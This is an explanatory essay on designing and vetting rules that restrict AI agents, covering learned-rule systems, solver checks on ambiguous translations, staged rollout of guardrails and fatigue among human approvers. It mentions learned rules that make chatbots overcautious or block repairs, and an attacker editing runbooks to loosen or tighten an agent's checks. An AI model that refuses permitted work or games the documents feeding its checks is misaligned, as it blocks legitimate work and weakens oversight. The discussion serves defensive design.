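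Xiao and colleagues ran three rounds of similar tasks with AIR, their system that writes a rule after each incident. The set of rules grew in the second round and stayed the same in the third, and incidents became much rarer. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many harmless plans the rules stopped.

Satellites are also an easy case to test by simulation, because whether a handover works depends on physics. A simulation can't show whether colleagues expect to hear about a migration before it starts.

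### Storing rules without a test

*MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores new rules "without a separate rule-validation step". The system is meant to make chatbots safer in education, finance and management. When an evaluator model flags an answer as unsafe, the chatbot revises it until the evaluator accepts the new version. Another model then condenses the correction into a rule for the system to store.

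Across 14 models, MENTOR reduced the share of unsafe answers from 57.8% to 4.4% on risky test questions it had not used to build its rules. But MENTOR also relies on expert-written rules and the live correction loop, so this figure doesn't show that the learned rules are sound. If the evaluator wrongly flags a harmless answer, the system will turn that mistake into a rule for similar questions. Such a rule may make a chatbot overcautious, and the same design in a database tool could block a repair.

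### Translating the text more than once

An ambiguous sentence may produce a different rule each time a model translates it. To use this as a test, a program has several translations made and has a solver compare them. Translations A and B are equivalent if neither of these statements has a solution:

A ∧ ¬B

B ∧ ¬A

For the shop's evening rule, A might forbid migrations that start during the rush, while B might forbid any migration running at any point during it. The solver would then return a case where they differ, such as a migration from 17:55 to 18:10. An engineer can answer a question about that case much more easily than a question about the formulas.

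Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. The translations disagreed for 12 of them. Two requirements set limits for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on how to treat a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The model then reworded the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. Any clear wording can produce agreement, even if it has the wrong meaning, so a person still has to confirm that the model chose the right one.

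Checking rules for contradictions is not enough, because a wrong rule can be consistent with the others. Hall and Eiers put a fault into each requirement in turn, and all 64 faulty sets were free of contradictions. Comparing each faulty requirement with the original caught 63 of the faults, but an extractor usually has no correct original to compare with.

Amazon uses repeated translation in a commercial service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports a *soundness* above 99%, meaning that less than 1% of all decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives fuller figures for 1,689 decisions.

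| | One translation | Three translations that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of valid answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |

Requiring agreement removed almost two-thirds of the wrong approvals and almost half of the right ones. On this benchmark, AWS's service approved about one in seven correct answers. A customer might expect it to recognize nearly all of them, because AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses.

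These figures are limited evidence about extracting rules, because the service translates each answer three times but the policy only once. Disagreement between translations is also less disruptive when the text is a rule, because the rule goes to an engineer once, while a chatbot's customer may wait every time an answer is rejected.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that a translation is right, either. Models trained on similar text could all take "leave orders alone" to cover every write. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists fitting a formula to the common cases as a typical fault of models, and several models could easily share it. Instead of relying on a second model, *FOL-Proof* (2026) compares the translation with readings derived from a grammar of English. But it accepts any reading the grammar allows, even if the writer meant a different one.

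The program also has to compare the formulas themselves. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which someone reverses a "greater than" sign and the solver still finds that the formula has a solution.

### Asking experts about cases

People are poor at checking a rule by reading it. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to compare two versions of a cloud access policy that looked different but allowed the same requests. From the text alone, 44% saw that the new version added no access, and 39% saw that it removed none. When a tool showed them what the policies allowed, those figures rose to 95% and 93%. Everyone worked from the text first, so practice may explain some of the gain, though probably not most of it.

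An engineer reviewing an extracted rule should see how it would apply in specific cases. Boundary cases are the most useful because the rule's wording rarely settles them.

| Question about the shop | What a "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|
| May a migration of orders run from 17:55 to 18:10? | The rule covers only migrations that start during the rush |
| May someone migrate orders at 19:00 on a Sunday? | The rule applies only on some days |
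| May a bulk correction lock orders at 19:00? | The recorded reason is wrong or incomplete |
| May someone migrate orders at 19:00 to stop the disk filling up? | The rule has an emergency exception |

It is better to ask people how they work before showing them the rule, since someone who has just read a plausible rule may answer to fit it. Asking two people separately can reveal that they hold different norms, like the two engineers who disagreed about "critical" security problems. Their answers may still describe how work ought to go rather than how it does, so it helps to compare them with what happened last time.

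A solver can also generate the test cases. Amazon's service derives them from the translated policy, each with the outcome that the translation implies, and a reviewer who disagrees with an outcome has found a fault. In a case study of Ryanair's customer service policy, An and colleagues spent several hours on this and other kinds of manual review. Wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 in 62 tests, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The sample is small, and only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers. The review also found questions that no model could have settled. For example, one sentence offers a refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it.

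### Who can turn a habit into an obligation

A rule can pass every test and still lack authority. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which describes approval steps for AI workflows, argues that a rule letting a system skip human review isn't authorized just because people have always agreed with the system's proposals. The rule also needs a declared scope and a statement of which cases its check covers.

The same should hold for a rule that restricts work. At the shop, the engineer who ran the extraction can propose the evening rule, and the on-call lead can say whether it would be practical. The decision belongs to the database owner, who is responsible for the orders table and would have to defend the delays the rule would cause.

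The owner can apply a rule to agents without applying it to colleagues. For example, a team may trust experienced engineers to judge when a migration is safe but still require agents to ask. This makes approval simpler because nobody has to establish whether the habit was ever a norm among people. The rule should be recorded as a new decision about agents, or a later extraction may count it as evidence of how the whole team works. RepoNorm makes a similar separation by leaving a norm's original status unchanged when a maintainer accepts it.

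### From observation to blocking

Tests before approval can't cover everything, so a new check should start with little power.

| Stage | What happens to a flagged action | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | It goes ahead, and the check logs it | People have labeled enough flags to show that most are correct |
| Warn | The agent sees the rule and its reason, and may continue | Agents rarely have a good reason to continue |
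| Block or escalate | It stops, or waits for a person | The rule stays here until its reason expires or false blocks mount up |

The harm on each side again determines how many flags must be correct. Recommendations should stay at the second stage. It should also be possible to move a rule back down without a long process when engineers report false blocks.

Observation doesn't work for rare and dangerous acts. Agents might delete a production volume only once a year, and it is too risky to let the first deletion through just to log whether the check was right. A check on such an act should start by escalating to a person.

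The response can also get stricter within a single task. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail first sends the agent an explanation of what is wrong with a tool call and lets it try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history.

### Exceptions

The person who can grant an exception has to be available when the agent needs one. The database owner sets the evening rule, but the on-call lead is the natural person to approve a single migration at 19:00. That approval shouldn't change the rule, and the agent must not be able to approve its own exceptions.

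A log of exceptions is also a test of the rule. If the lead approves nine out of ten exception requests, the rule is probably too broad, and the owner should narrow it. The lead may also have stopped reading the requests. A close look at a few approved requests should show which explanation is right.

### Who can edit the sources

If an agent's rules come from documents, anyone who can edit the documents may be able to change what the agent is allowed to do. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP02 Establish operational knowledge management systems* advises teams to let members add and update entries "without heavy process overhead", with an audit every quarter. This is good advice for a knowledge base that people read with some skepticism. But if a program turns the entries straight into rules, someone without database access could add "the on-call lead has approved all evening migrations" to a runbook, and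 the check would loosen at the next extraction. An agent with permission to tidy the wiki could do the same by accident.

The documents can stay editable as long as they are kept separate from the rules in force. If they were locked, people would stop keeping them up to date. An edit produces only a proposed change, and the old rule stays active until its owner approves the new one. Each rule should point to the exact version of the text that the owner saw. Changes that add a restriction also need the owner's approval, because an attacker could use one to stop agents from making urgent repairs.

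### Whether human review is enough

One problem with having an engineer read every rule instead of running most of these tests is the amount of reading. RepoNorm's larger set has about 450 entries for each version of a fairly small project, which would take 15 hours to read at two minutes per entry. Checking a random sample, as Zalando does with its summaries, is much faster, but it only estimates how many entries are wrong and doesn't find the wrong ones outside the sample.

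The second problem is that people can stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are probably harmless.

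A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The software vendor Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier did better, but the decline within a session is what one would expect from tired reviewers.

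Approving a rule differs from approving a command, and a reviewer with more time should do better. Still, suppose reviewers caught only 13.6% of faulty rules and never rejected a good one. Precision would rise from 86% to about 88%, and the chance that five rules are all correct would rise from 47% to 52%. If reviewers caught 90% of faulty rules, that chance would be 92%. The benefit of review therefore depends almost entirely on how carefully people do it.

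People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, although people may also have more opinions about plans. This is a reason to ask an engineer a few substantial questions about a rule after automatic tests have removed its obvious faults and before it takes effect.

It is tempting to write rules that defer the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 35 participants wrote 140 rules for an AI agent. Of those rules, 114 told the agent to ask each time, and only 26 settled anything in advance. Asking is sensible in a rare emergency, but as a default it sends the decision back to someone who may already have approved 50 requests that day.
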